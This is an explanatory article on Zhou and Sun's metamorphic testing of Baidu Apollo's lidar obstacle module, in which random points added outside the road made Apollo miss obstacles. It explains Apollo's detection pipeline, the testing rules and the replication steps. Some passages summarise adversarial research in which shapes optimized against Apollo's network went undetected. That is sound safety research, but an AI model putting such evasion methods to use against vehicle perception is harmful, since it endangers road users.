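# Random lidar points outside the road that made Baidu Apollo miss obstacles

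## Lidar, Apollo and testing without known right answers

Apollo is driving software that the Chinese internet company Baidu develops and publishes openly. In March 2018, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun of the University of Wollongong in Australia reported that adding a few random points to the laser sensor's data could make Apollo miss cars and pedestrians on the road. Every added point lay outside the area where cars can drive, and sometimes 10 points were enough in a scan of more than 100,000. Zhou and Sun (2019) give the full account in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, published in *Communications of the ACM*.

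### The sensor and the software

Lidar, short for "light detection and ranging", measures distance with laser light. The sensor fires a short pulse, which bounces off the first surface in its way, and times the return. Light travels at a known speed *c*, so if the pulse returns after time *t*, the surface is *ct*/2 away. A pulse returns from 120 metres away in about 0.8 millionths of a second. The distance and the direction of the beam together fix one point in three-dimensional space.

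The scans in the study came from a Velodyne HDL-64E, a lidar mounted on top of the car. It covers a full circle horizontally and 26.8 degrees vertically, reaches up to 120 metres, and produces more than a million points per second. The points from one full sweep make up a frame. Each point has three coordinates and a reflected intensity, the strength of the returning light, which is much higher for a number plate than for a dark coat. The points aren't labelled by object, so software has to work out that a small upright group of them among the returns from asphalt, walls and leaves is a pedestrian.

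Apollo's lidar obstacle module turns each frame into a list of obstacles. Apollo is the onboard software of Baidu's self-driving vehicles, and Baidu also offered it to other companies that wanted to build their own. Baidu put the source code and documentation on GitHub and released sensor recordings from real roads. The study depended on this public release, because it let Zhou and Sun run Apollo's code on Baidu's recordings without asking permission. They had no access to the software of Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona that same month.

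### The test oracle problem

To test a program, someone runs it on an input and decides whether the output is correct. The means of deciding is called a test oracle. Often it is an expected value, such as the pay an accountant calculates to check a payroll program. Other programs have no such value available, which testers call the oracle problem. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives complicated numerical simulations and the code that compilers generate as examples, because predicting the right output is difficult and error-prone. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) notes that such programs have been called "untestable", since testing brings little benefit if nobody can tell a right output from a wrong one.

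Lidar software belongs in this group. A patient person can mark the cars in a picture of one frame. But a sensor that produces a million points per second, at 100,000 points per frame, records about ten frames a second, or some 36,000 in an hour of driving. For each frame, the checker would have to find every obstacle, including the distant and half-hidden ones, and compare the result with the software's list. Companies pay people to label some lidar frames to train neural networks, but nobody can label everything that a fleet of cars records.

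There are ways to test without a human checker, but they have problems too. One is to write a full specification of correct behaviour and have a computer compare the system's output with it. For a self-driving car, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) argue, that would essentially mean recreating the logic of a human driver. Another is to run several independent programs on the same input and look for disagreements. *Metamorphic Testing for Cybersecurity* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2016), which Zhou co-wrote, discusses a case in which researchers did this with programs that check websites' security certificates. A disagreement showed that at least one program was wrong, but not which one, and all of them could have been wrong. For Apollo, the tester would also have needed a second complete lidar system able to work from the same sensor and map.

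The problem has persisted since the Apollo study. *Validating Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, 2025), a doctoral thesis on testing autonomous vehicles and simulators, treats it as one of the field's main challenges.

### Fuzzing

Fuzzing is a form of testing that needs no expected output. A tool feeds the program random or partly random inputs, usually in very large numbers. Many fuzzers start from a valid input and modify it. *Ffuzz*, a paper on one such tool, lists the usual methods: flipping single bits, deleting or duplicating blocks of data, and inserting values at the edge of the permitted range. The tester then checks whether the program crashes or hangs.

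Fuzzing runs so well without supervision because a crash needs no interpretation. In another paper, Zhou and Sun use a classification by Earl Barr and colleagues in which crash detection is an "implicit" oracle. This oracle works for nearly any program because hardly any are supposed to crash.

Wrong answers give no such signal. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes will miss a calculator that returns 3 for 1 + 1. The Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was a serious error of this type. The affected messages contain some data and a number that states its length. The programmer assumed that the two would always agree and wrote no check, so an attacker who stated too large a length could receive other contents of the server's memory. The server kept running, so simple fuzzing could not find the flaw, as Chen, Kuo and colleagues explain.

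Lidar software also fails without showing an error. Suppose a tester adds random points to a frame and runs Apollo on it. Apollo outputs a list of obstacles in the proper format. If a pedestrian is missing, the list looks exactly like a correct list for a road with one fewer pedestrian.

### Metamorphic testing

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way to detect wrong answers without knowing the right ones. Testers normally set a test aside once it has revealed no error. The three advised them to assume that the program is still faulty, and to use the old input and its output to build new inputs that might expose the fault. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two places in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that no shorter path exists. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest path from B to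 A must be as long as the shortest path from A to B. The tester can swap the two ends and run the program again, and if the lengths differ, at least one answer is wrong.

The comparison need not be an equality. Take a search engine, an example that Segura and colleagues work through with Google. Write Count(*q*) for the number of results for a query *q*, and *q* + *k* for the same query with an extra keyword. An extra condition can only narrow a search, so

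Count(*q*) ≥ Count(*q* + *k*).

A search for "metamorphic" returned about 4.2 million results, and a search for "metamorphic testing" returned 8,380. Nobody knows how many web pages really contain the word "metamorphic", but this test doesn't require that number. If the longer query had returned more results than the shorter one, say five million, the engine would have been at fault.

A rule of this sort is called a metamorphic relation. It relates two or more inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, … and their outputs *f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂), …, and it must hold if the program is correct. The original input is the source test case, and the input derived from it is the follow-up test case. In the Google example, the source test case is "metamorphic" and the follow-up test case is "metamorphic testing".

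Breaking the relation is stronger evidence than satisfying it. If the outputs break the relation, the program is faulty, provided that the relation really is a requirement, but the tester still has to find out which output is wrong. If the outputs satisfy the relation, the program may still be faulty. A search engine that returned nothing for any query would pass every time, because both result counts would be zero. Similarly, the test would not reveal that lidar software had missed a pedestrian both before and after a change to the frame. Chen, Kuo and colleagues therefore write that the method alleviates the oracle problem, and they accept that it may find slightly fewer faults than a true oracle would.

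### Random inputs with a pass-or-fail rule

Fuzzing can generate any number of inputs for metamorphic testing. The metamorphic relation then provides an automatic way to check the outputs, which fuzzing alone can only check for crashes. In the search example, Segura and colleagues suggest using a random word generator. It picks "algorithm", then adds a second word to make "algorithm colour", and a script compares the two counts. The script can repeat this until it finds a violation or runs out of time.

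Zhou and Sun started with real frames that Baidu's engineers had recorded on the road and randomized only the change, adding a handful of points at random positions outside the drivable area. Roughly, their rule was that such points, like stray returns from above a pavement or behind a hedge, must not make an obstacle already detected on the road disappear. The points had to be off the road because a random point in the middle of a lane could belong to a real object, and the tester could not then say in advance how the list of obstacles should change.

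Once the rule is fixed, each test consists of running the software twice and comparing the results, so a computer can do thousands of tests without anyone looking at a frame. These tests also catch an error that plain fuzzing misses, in which the software produces a well-formed list of obstacles but leaves out a pedestrian.

### Earlier tests of drones and steering networks

Other researchers had already applied metamorphic relations to autonomous vehicles. Lindvall, Porter and colleagues (2017), in *Metamorphic Model-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems*, tested drone control software in a simulated world. They rotated or shifted the whole scene, obstacles included, and expected the drone to fly as before. However, the obstacle-avoidance algorithm misbehaved at certain numerical values, and the drone crashed. The drone also had trouble landing in some orientations because the researchers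 had rotated every object except the sun, so a shadow now fell across the landing pad. The two scenes were therefore not quite equivalent, but the weakness in the drone's vision system was real, and the team replaced the sensor with one less sensitive to light.

Tian and colleagues used a tool called DeepTest to test three neural networks that had placed second, third and sixth in a public self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network receives pictures from a camera and outputs a steering angle. DeepTest altered the pictures with effects such as blur, fog, rain and changes of brightness, on the principle that a car should steer much the same way on the same road in any weather. They compared each network's steering angle on an altered picture with the angle labelled on the original, and counted an error when the squared difference exceeded λ times the network's average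 squared error on unaltered pictures. With λ set to 5, DeepTest reported 6,339 errors across the three networks, 130 of which they judged to be false alarms after checking by hand. The count depended heavily on λ. For simple changes such as blur and brightness, raising λ from 1 to 10 cut the count from 23,391 to 3. After they retrained one network with some of the foggy and rainy images, its mean squared error on fog fell from 0.18 to 0.10.

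The Udacity networks were competition entries that only steered, using camera data. Zhou and Sun instead tested the lidar software of Apollo, a complete driving system that was already controlling cars on the road. Their rule also needed no labels or tolerance, because an obstacle either stays on the list or drops off it. They ran the lidar obstacle module by itself on recorded frames, without a moving car or the radar and cameras that such a car may also carry.

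## How Apollo turned a lidar scan into a list of obstacles

Zhou and Sun tested one part of Apollo, the lidar obstacle module. In Apollo's documented architecture for version 2.0, the driving modules depend on what perception detects. A prediction module estimates where each obstacle will move, a planning module chooses a path around them, and a control module turns that path into commands such as throttle and brake. If the lidar module and the radar both miss a pedestrian, the planning module can't take her into account when it chooses a path.

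Baidu's specification, *3D Obstacle Perception*, which Zhou and Sun quote, divides Apollo's obstacle perception module into five stages. Zhou and Sun ran three of them: a filter that picks out the points on the road, a segmentation stage that uses a neural network to group points into obstacles, and a routine that fits a box around each obstacle. They left out the tracker, which follows obstacles from frame to frame, and a final step that keeps an obstacle's type from switching back and forth along its track.

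Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), two of whom worked at Baidu Research, describe the same stages for Apollo 2.0 in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*. The next release, version 2.5, relied on a camera and a radar. Apollo's *Perception* (2018) dates version 2.5 to April 19, 2018, about six weeks after Zhou and Sun reported the fault.

### The region-of-interest filter

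The filter receives a frame and a high-definition map, a very detailed map that Baidu prepares in advance. The map marks the drivable area (road surfaces and junctions), which Apollo calls the region of interest (ROI). It stores this area as polygons, each an ordered list of corners. The filter has to find which lidar points lie inside these polygons.

The polygons are in world coordinates, while the lidar measures each point relative to the car, so Apollo converts both to a local coordinate system with the sensor at its origin. As the car moves, the same stretch of kerb gets new coordinates in every frame.

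Comparing 100,000 points with every edge of every polygon would be slow, so Apollo first draws the polygons on a grid, which it then uses as a lookup table. The grid reaches 70 metres from the sensor in each direction and has cells 0.25 metres wide, which makes 560 × 560 = 313,600 cells. Each cell holds one bit, 1 if it is in the ROI and 0 if it isn't, so the whole table takes up about 39 kilobytes. Apollo fills in the table with a scan-line algorithm, which goes through the grid one line at a time, finds where the polygon edges cross the line, and sets the cells between the crossings to 1.

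Apollo then checks whether each point lies within the square that the table covers and, if so, reads the bit for the point's cell. For example, a point 12.3 metres ahead of the sensor and 3.1 metres to the right is in cell (12.3 + 70) / 0.25 ≈ 329 in one direction and (−3.1 + 70) / 0.25 ≈ 267 in the other, counting from the rear right corner of the square. If that cell contains a 1, the point is in the ROI. The sensor can reach 120 metres, so some points fall outside the square, and the filter leaves them out whatever the map shows there.

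The filter ignores height because it works from a bird's-eye view (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*). A point on a branch five metres above the lane is in the ROI, while a point on a person standing on the pavement is not. Apollo can extend the ROI beyond the polygons by a set distance, but the default is zero.

The filter outputs the indices of the points inside the ROI. It doesn't delete the off-road points (those outside the ROI), so the segmentation stage receives the complete frame along with the list of indices.

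### The grid and the eight cell features

Segmentation means dividing the points into groups, one for each object. Apollo does this with a convolutional neural network, a type of network originally developed for images. Lidar points lie wherever the laser hit something rather than on a regular grid like pixels, so Apollo first converts the frame into a kind of image, seen from directly above.

This conversion loses information because points at the same spot on the map go into the same cell regardless of height. According to *LiDAR point-cloud processing based on projection methods* (Yang, Mentasti and colleagues, 2020), engineers accept the loss because the main alternative takes far more computation. That alternative divides space into small cubes and runs a three-dimensional network on them, with much of the computation spent on empty cubes. Objects are also less likely to hide one another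 in a view from above than in a view from the front.

The image has 512 × 512 cells and reaches 60 metres from the sensor in each direction, so each cell is 120 / 512 ≈ 0.23 metres wide. It is separate from the filter's lookup table, which has slightly larger cells and reaches further. Most of the image's 262,144 cells are empty in any frame, because there are more than twice as many cells as points and the points bunch together on nearby surfaces.

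Apollo describes each cell with eight numbers, called cell features. For example, a cell centred 8 metres ahead of the sensor and 6 metres to the left might contain three points, at heights of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 metres above the road, with intensities of 20, 30 and 70.

| Cell feature | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum height | Height of the highest point | 1.4 m |
| Intensity of the highest point | Strength of the light returning from that point | 70 |
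| Mean height | Average height of all points in the cell | 1.0 m |
| Mean intensity | Average intensity of all points in the cell | 40 |
| Count | Number of points in the cell | 3 |
| Direction | Angle from the sensor to the centre of the cell | 37° to the left |
| Distance | Distance from the sensor to the centre of the cell | 10 m |
| Occupied | 1 if the cell contains any points, otherwise 0 | 1 |

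Direction and distance never change for a given cell. The other six features depend on the points in it, and when there are few, adding one can change those features a lot. Cao, Zhou and colleagues give formulas for adding points to a cell. The new count is the sum of the old and added counts. The new mean height is the average of the old and added mean heights, weighted by the number of points in each group, and the new mean intensity is calculated the same way. The new maximum height is the greater of the two maximum heights, and the intensity recorded with it is that of the same point.

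Suppose a fourth point lands in the example cell at a height of 2.2 metres with an intensity of 100. The maximum height rises to 2.2 metres and the intensity of the highest point rises to 100. The mean height becomes (3 × 1.0 + 2.2) / 4 = 1.3 metres, the mean intensity becomes 55, and the count becomes 4. The new point therefore changes five of the cell's eight features, and it would have changed six if the cell had been empty.

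Apollo can compute the features from the ROI points alone or, with its full-cloud setting switched on, from every point in the frame.

### The neural network

The network is a stack of layers that takes the 512 × 512 grid, with eight features per cell, and returns a set of predictions for every cell. A convolutional layer computes new numbers for each cell by multiplying the numbers in that cell and its neighbours by fixed weights and adding the results. The weights are learned from labelled frames and are the same everywhere on the grid. Apollo then replaces negative results with zero, which lets the stack represent more than a single weighted sum could.

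The first half of the network, the encoder, reduces the grid's resolution step by step, so each number summarizes an increasingly large patch of ground. This helps the network distinguish the side of a lorry from a wall. The second half, the decoder, restores the original resolution so that every cell gets its own predictions. A cell's predictions therefore depend on the features of a wide area around it as well as on its own.

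Yang and colleagues describe a version of the network for 16-beam lidars. Its encoder has 15 convolutional layers, and its decoder has 10 layers that do the reverse. Skip connections between the two help recover fine detail that would otherwise be lost at low resolution. This version uses a 672 × 672 grid and six features, so the network Zhou and Sun tested with a 64-beam lidar may have had a different number of layers.

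For each cell, the network predicts:

- **Centre offset:** the direction and distance from the cell to the centre of the object it belongs to.
- **Objectness:** the probability that the cell is part of an obstacle.
- **Positiveness:** a confidence score for the detection, which Apollo later averages over all the cells of an obstacle.
- **Object height:** the height of the whole object.
- **Class probabilities:** how likely the object is to be a vehicle, a pedestrian, a cyclist or something unknown.

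Apollo predicts obstacles from patterns that its neural network learned in training, so a cell with many points in it doesn't automatically become part of an obstacle. Cao, Zhou and colleagues saw this when they tried to create fake obstacles by inserting points into Baidu's recordings. Apollo didn't report an obstacle for any of their 100 random patterns, each of which had 160 points and was four to six metres from the car. Yang and colleagues built a simpler detector without a neural network, which removes the road surface and marks a cell as occupied if the number of remaining points in it exceeds a threshold.

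The network also makes mistakes on ordinary scans. *Automated Driving Systems Data Acquisition and Processing Platform* (Xia, Meng and colleagues, 2022) ran it on recordings from two cars with 32-beam lidars. It missed a few objects and took some small buildings, trees and large rubbish bins for vehicles. When Yang and colleagues tried the 16-beam version on a motor-racing circuit in Monza, it failed to detect a van driving directly ahead of their car. They suggest that the network had learned from vehicles whose side and rear were both visible, which look L-shaped from above. The lidar returned only a few points from the van's rear. Neither study used the 64-beam lidar from Zhou and Sun's test, which returns many more points per object, so these results don't show how often the network would have failed in that test. A note in Apollo's specification describes the supplied network as "a sample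 for experiment purpose only".

### Clustering and clean-up

Apollo now has predictions for 262,144 separate cells but has not yet grouped them into obstacles. It uses the centre offsets to work out which cells belong together. From each cell, it draws an arrow to the cell where the predicted centre lies. If the predictions are good, all the arrows from one car end near the middle of that car.

A union-find algorithm then groups the cells that the arrows connect, directly or through other cells. The arrows from a single object may end in two or three neighbouring cells, so Apollo also merges groups whose end points are next to each other. It leaves out empty cells and cells with an objectness below 0.5, and treats what remains of each group as a candidate obstacle. Apollo then adds up the class probabilities of the candidate's cells and assigns it the type with the highest total.

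Apollo then averages the positiveness of each candidate's cells to get a confidence score, and averages their predicted heights to get an object height. It discards points more than 0.5 metres above that height. If the predicted height for a pedestrian is 1.7 metres, for example, Apollo drops any points above 2.2 metres, which might come from an overhead branch. Finally, it deletes candidates with a confidence score below 0.1 or with fewer than 3 points.

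According to Cao, Xiao and colleagues, only ROI points count towards this minimum, so an off-road point can't help a candidate pass. They say a candidate needs more than 3 points, whereas Apollo's specification would accept exactly 3. The difference would only matter for obstacles that the lidar barely registers.

All these thresholds are sharp. Apollo fully counts a cell with an objectness of 0.50 but ignores one with 0.49. It reports a candidate obstacle with a confidence score of 0.10 but deletes one with 0.09. A tiny change in the network's predictions can therefore leave the final list unchanged or remove an obstacle from it.

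### Fitting the boxes

Each remaining candidate is a set of points, often from only one or two sides of the object, because the laser can't reach the far side. The box builder estimates the full outline. It draws a polygon around the points as seen from above, then tries aligning a box with each edge of the polygon. For each edge, it projects the other corners onto the line through that edge. The distance between the two projections furthest apart is the box's length, and the distance from the line to the furthest corner is its width. The box builder keeps the box with the smallest area.

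The box is mainly meant to show which way an obstacle is facing, which is hard to tell from a few scattered points. For instance, the lidar might return points from a parked car's rear bumper and left side. The smallest box around that L shape lines up with the car, so its long side points either the way the car is facing or the exact opposite way.

The result is a list of obstacles, each with a position, a size and a type. Zhou and Sun compared these lists. In the documented procedure, the box builder never removes an obstacle. The ROI filter looks up each point separately, so it can't remove an obstacle whose own points stay the same. If an obstacle disappears when only other points have changed, the cause must therefore be in the segmentation stage.

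### A pedestrian in a few cells

The thresholds matter most for small objects. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers the area of almost 150 cells. A pedestrian about half a metre wide is only a little over two cells across and covers the area of four or five, but may touch about nine because the outline won't line up with the grid. The laser reaches only the side facing the sensor, so the pedestrian's points fall in about four to nine cells.

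A distant obstacle also produces few points. In a real scan from the same model of lidar, Cao, Xiao and colleagues found about 2,000 beam directions horizontally and 60 vertically. If the directions were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams would be about 13 centimetres apart horizontally and 31 centimetres apart vertically at a distance of 40 metres. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall would then produce a grid of roughly 4 by 5 points, or about 20 of the more than 100,000 in the scan.

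Suppose these 20 points fall in six cells, and the network gives the cells objectness values between 0.52 and 0.58. (These numbers are illustrative.) All six values are above 0.5, and Apollo reports a pedestrian. If something then lowers each value by 0.09, all six fall below 0.5 and Apollo no longer reports the pedestrian, even though her 20 points have not moved.

She can also disappear when only one cell changes. Say the six cells pass the objectness test and have positiveness values of 0.20, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.07. The average is 0.12, just above the threshold of 0.1. If the first cell drops from 0.20 to 0.05, the average falls to 0.095 and Apollo deletes the whole candidate. The same drop in one cell of a 150-cell car would lower the car's average by only 0.001.

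A pedestrian whose scores are far above the thresholds would stay on the list despite changes of this size. But obstacles can also merge, which shortens the list without dropping anyone entirely. If two people walk side by side and the network's predicted centres for them shift into neighbouring cells, Apollo combines the two groups and reports one obstacle instead of two.

An experiment by Cao, Xiao and colleagues supports the idea that small objects are easier for Apollo to miss. They used an optimization program to reshape cubes so that the network's positiveness score would fall, then inserted the objects into a real lidar scan at 45 combinations of position and orientation. Apollo missed the 50-centimetre-wide objects in 32 of the 45 cases and the 75-centimetre-wide ones in 23. A cruder method, which tried random changes and kept the best, hid objects of those two sizes in 28 and 16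 cases. But the shapes were designed to evade detection, and two sizes are too few to establish how the risk depends on size.

The researchers also 3D-printed one of the objects they had designed to be hard to detect, put it on a road and drove past it with a lidar. Apollo failed to detect it in all 36 frames. When they drove past an ordinary box of the same size, Apollo missed it in 6 of 18 frames.

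## The rule the test checked

Zhou and Sun needed a rule that a program could check on any frame without knowing what was on the road. They stated it for a pair of frames. The source frame is a recorded frame, and the follow-up frame has the same points plus a small number of extra ones, scattered at random outside the ROI. If O is the set of obstacles that Apollo's lidar obstacle module reports for the source frame, and O′ is the set it reports for the follow-up frame, then

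O ⊆ O′.

The symbol ⊆ means "is a subset of", so every obstacle in O must also be in O′. Apollo may report new obstacles in the follow-up frame, but it must still report every obstacle it reported in the source frame.

Like the rule for Google's result counts, this one lets the two outputs differ only in one direction. A tester could also require every obstacle Apollo reports to lie on the road, but checking this takes only one frame. In their 2018 review of metamorphic testing, Chen, Zhou and colleagues don't count such single-input rules as metamorphic relations.

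### Where the rule comes from

Zhou and Sun derived the rule from Baidu's description of the ROI filter. According to Apollo's specification, the filter removes background objects such as buildings and trees and passes the points inside the ROI to the segmentation stage. If the software works exactly as specified, the filter looks up each point separately, using the same map for both frames. It would therefore keep the same original points each time and reject all the extra points, because they lie outside the ROI. The later stages would then receive identical points and return identical lists.

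In symbols, let A be the source frame, A′ the follow-up frame, F the filter and S all the later stages together. Then F(A) = F(A′), so

O = S(F(A)) = S(F(A′)) = O′.

This argument supports a stricter rule than the stated one, requiring the two lists to be equal no matter how many extra points there are. The argument assumes that the later stages ignore off-road points completely. The description suggests that they do, but Baidu may not have built the software that way. The argument also assumes that these stages return the same list every time they receive the same points.

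Zhou and Sun also justified the rule by noting that the extra points could represent small particles in the air or sensor noise. If an insect is flying 100 metres away, well off the road, the car should still detect a pedestrian in front of it.

The insect example doesn't depend on how Apollo works, so it would also apply to another company's software. But it supports a weaker rule than the filter argument does. It covers only the loss of obstacles, not the appearance of false ones, and only a small number of extra points.

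### Equality, subset and count

In the experiments, Zhou and Sun didn't check whether O was a subset of O′. They compared the lengths of the two lists, which was easier to program. If |O| is the number of obstacles in O, the condition they checked was

|O| ≤ |O′|.

The documented filter seems to imply the equality rule, O = O′. The researchers stated the subset rule, O ⊆ O′, and checked the count rule, |O| ≤ |O′|.

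The equality rule implies the subset rule, because if the two sets are the same, every obstacle in O is also in O′. The subset rule implies the count rule, because if O′ contains every obstacle in O, it has at least as many.

Neither implication works in reverse. To see why, let L be the number of obstacles lost (those in O but not in O′) and G the number gained (those in O′ but not in O). Obstacles on both lists cancel out when one length is subtracted from the other, so

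|O| − |O′| = L − G.

The equality rule requires both L and G to be zero, the subset rule requires only L to be zero, and the count rule requires only that L is no greater than G. The table applies the three rules to a road with one car and one pedestrian, both reported by Apollo in the source frame.

| Obstacles in O′ | Lost | Gained | Equality rule | Subset rule | Count rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
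| Car, pedestrian | 0 | 0 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Car, pedestrian, false cyclist | 0 | 1 | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Car, false cyclist | 1 | 1 | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| Car | 1 | 0 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

A car that brakes for a false cyclist may be hit from behind, and the subset rule doesn't catch this error. The count rule misses a worse one, in which Apollo loses the pedestrian and reports a cyclist who doesn't exist. Both lists have two entries, so the test passes. It would also pass if Apollo lost the pedestrian and reported the car as two separate obstacles.

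Hu, Salay and colleagues divide the equality rule into the same two requirements in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (2020). After a change that wouldn't affect what a person sees, a detector must still find everything it found before and must find nothing new. They tried this on YOLO v4, a program that detects objects in photographs, by adding imperceptible noise to a picture of a street. YOLO then detected a car that it had missed in the original picture. This improvement breaks the equality rule but not the subset rule.

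Testers say that one rule subsumes another if it detects a failure in every case where the other does. In *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025), which covers software that locates parts of the body in pictures, the researchers had to measure how often this happened. They found no clear pattern, even where one might expect a test with slight blur to catch every failure that a test with heavy blur catches. The three Apollo rules don't need to be measured this way because they all apply to the same two lists. Any pair of frames that fails the count rule must also fail the subset rule.

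Every violation found with the shortcut was therefore also a violation of the stated rule, but the shortcut could miss some. Apollo broke the subset rule in at least as many pairs as Zhou and Sun counted.

### What a violation means

A violation is a pair of frames with |O| > |O′|. Let T be the correct list of obstacles on the road. The extra points are all off the road, so T is the same for both frames. If Apollo's lists O and O′ were both correct, they would both equal T and have the same length. In a violation their lengths differ, so at least one list is wrong.

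The tester can't tell from the lengths of the two lists whether Apollo missed a real obstacle or stopped reporting a false one. Suppose it reports three obstacles in the source frame and two in the follow-up frame. It may have missed a real pedestrian, which is dangerous. But the third obstacle may have been false, such as a patch of road surface that the network classified as a vehicle. The second list could then be the correct one, and the extra points would have improved the result by accident.

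Apollo may also have merged two neighbouring obstacles, such as two people walking side by side, into one. A car that steers around the combined box will still avoid both people. Or Apollo may have split one lorry into two obstacles in the source frame and correctly detected it as one in the follow-up frame.

All these cases reveal an error in at least one list, but they aren't equally dangerous. To tell them apart, someone has to look at the frames or compare them with labels. Metamorphic testing was supposed to make such human checking unnecessary, but it is still needed for the pairs that break the rule.

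Zhou and Sun also compared the numbers of cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown obstacles separately. A drop in one of these numbers can mean that Apollo missed an obstacle, or that it still detected the obstacle but gave it a different type. If a pedestrian becomes "unknown", the pedestrian count falls by one while the total stays the same. But counting by type can also reveal a loss that doesn't show in the total. In the table's example, Apollo loses a pedestrian and detects a false cyclist, so the total stays at two but the number of pedestrians falls from one to zero.

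A violation is evidence of a fault only if the rule itself is right. In *Bug or not Bug?*, Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues (2023) tested a small calculator program on random pairs of digits from 0 to 9. One of their rules was that multiplying both numbers by the same constant greater than 1 should increase their sum. The rule held in 99% of the tests, but it failed when both digits were zero, because the sum correctly stayed at zero. They note that working out whether a violation comes from a faulty program or a wrong rule is still manual work.

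Zhang uses the term "hypothesized metamorphic relation" for a rule that testers propose to explore a system. If the system breaks such a rule, the cause may be the tester's misunderstanding of the system rather than a defect.

Apollo's two lists can't both be correct, because the same people and cars are on the road in both frames and Apollo reported different numbers of them. Someone defending Apollo could similarly object that its neural network was meant to use off-road points. This would undermine the derivation from the filter, since the later stages would no longer receive identical input, but the lists would still conflict.

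### Matching obstacles by overlap

The subset rule is harder to check than the count rule because the tester has to decide when two reported obstacles are the same one. Each obstacle has a box whose position and size are decimal numbers. If the box around a pedestrian moves by a centimetre between the two lists, the original box is strictly no longer in O′, although Apollo still detects her. Her box can move even if her lidar points don't change, because the network may assign fewer of them to her.

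Wang and Su ran into this problem with photographs in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019). They pasted an extra object into a picture and required the detector's other results to stay the same. Exact equality was too strict because the detector's boxes shifted slightly. They therefore treated the results for the original picture as correct and accepted a new box if it overlapped the old one enough. *MultiTest* (2024), which applies a similar test to systems that combine a camera with lidar, also avoids exact equality because slight shifts would cause many false alarms.

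The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU). For two boxes *b* and *b*′ seen from above,

IoU = area of (*b* ∩ *b*′) / area of (*b* ∪ *b*′),

where ∩ means the area that both boxes cover and ∪ means the area that at least one of them covers. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that don't touch have an IoU of 0. To check the subset rule, a program would go through the boxes in O and look for a partner in O′ with an IoU above some threshold, often 0.5. Any box in O without a partner would count as lost. The program would ignore leftover boxes in O′, since the subset rule allows new obstacles.

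The tester now has to choose the threshold, and the choice affects small obstacles most. If a box of width *w* moves sideways by a distance *d* smaller than *w*, and keeps its size, then

IoU = (*w* − *d*) / (*w* + *d*).

The IoU is above 0.5 only if *d* is less than a third of *w*. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, the limit is about 17 centimetres, which is less than the width of one cell in Apollo's grid. For a car 1.8 metres wide, it is 60 centimetres. If both boxes move by 20 centimetres, the car's IoU is 0.8 and the pedestrian's is 0.43, so at a threshold of 0.5 the program would report the pedestrian as lost and the car as found.

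A lower threshold would allow more drift, but a lost obstacle could then be matched with something else nearby. Tian and colleagues describe the same trade-off for steering angles in *DeepTest* (2017), where a tight rule produces false alarms and a permissive one misses errors. The exact threshold may not matter much for photographs. When Wang and Su checked failures by hand at the end of their tests, they found only missed or invented objects, and no boxes that had drifted too far. But a pedestrian who covers a few cells of a lidar grid leaves less room for drift than most objects in a photograph.

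For Apollo, a program could avoid much of the drift by comparing points instead of boxes. Both frames contain the same points on the road, so the program could count how many of a pedestrian's original points still belong to one obstacle. IoU would then be the number of points that two obstacles share, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them.

With a threshold of 0.5, each obstacle can have at most one partner whose IoU is above the threshold, as long as no two obstacles on the same list share a point. Two partners would each need more than half of the obstacle's points, so they would have to share at least one. The result follows from a theorem in *Panoptic Segmentation* (2018), a paper on dividing images into objects. *The most general manner to injectively align true and predicted segments* (2022) points out that many other matching rules also guarantee that nothing has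 two partners.

If the IoU threshold is below 0.5, the tester must also decide whether two obstacles can match the same obstacle. *Redefining Instance Matching* (2026) distinguishes one-to-one matching, which forbids this, from many-to-one matching, which lets several obstacles in one set match the same obstacle in the other. Suppose Apollo merges two pedestrians with 20 points each into one obstacle with all 40. Each pedestrian has an IoU of 20/40 = 0.5 with the merged obstacle. If a match requires an IoU above 0.5, the program reports both pedestrians as lost. If the threshold is 0.4, it reports one as lost under one-to-one matching and neither under many-to-one matching.

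The count rule requires none of these choices. A one-to-one overlap test needs a separate match in O′ for every obstacle in O, so a pair of frames with |O| > |O′| would fail it at any threshold. Such a test would flag every violation that Zhou and Sun counted, and possibly more.

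## How the altered scans were made

Zhou and Sun took their frames from the main file of Baidu's public demo data. Baidu's engineers made this 8.93-gigabyte recording with a Velodyne HDL-64E lidar in real traffic on the morning of September 6, 2017. Everything in an altered frame except the added points therefore came from that drive.

### The procedure

A reader who wanted to repeat the experiment would follow these steps:

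1. Download the recording, demo-sensor-demo-apollo-1.5.bag, and draw 1,000 frames from it at random. These are the source frames.
2. Run the lidar obstacle module on each source frame. Save the ROI and the set of reported obstacles, O.
3. Find the lowest and highest points in the frame, and the lowest and highest intensities.
4. Create *n* new points. Give each one a random horizontal position outside the ROI, a random height between the lowest and highest, and a random intensity between the lowest and highest.
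5. Add the new points to a copy of the frame, without moving or deleting any of the original points. This is the follow-up frame.
6. Run the module on the follow-up frame and save the new set of obstacles, O′.
7. Count the obstacles in both sets, and record a violation if |O| > |O′|.
8. Do all of this with *n* = 10, then with *n* = 100 and *n* = 1,000, drawing 1,000 new source frames each time.

The three series took (1,000 + 1,000) × 3 = 6,000 runs. In a frame of 100,000 points, 10 extra points add 0.01% and 1,000 add 1%.

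The intensity limits given in steps 3 and 4 are partly a guess, because Zhou and Sun state the limits for height but write only that they used "a similar approach" for intensity.

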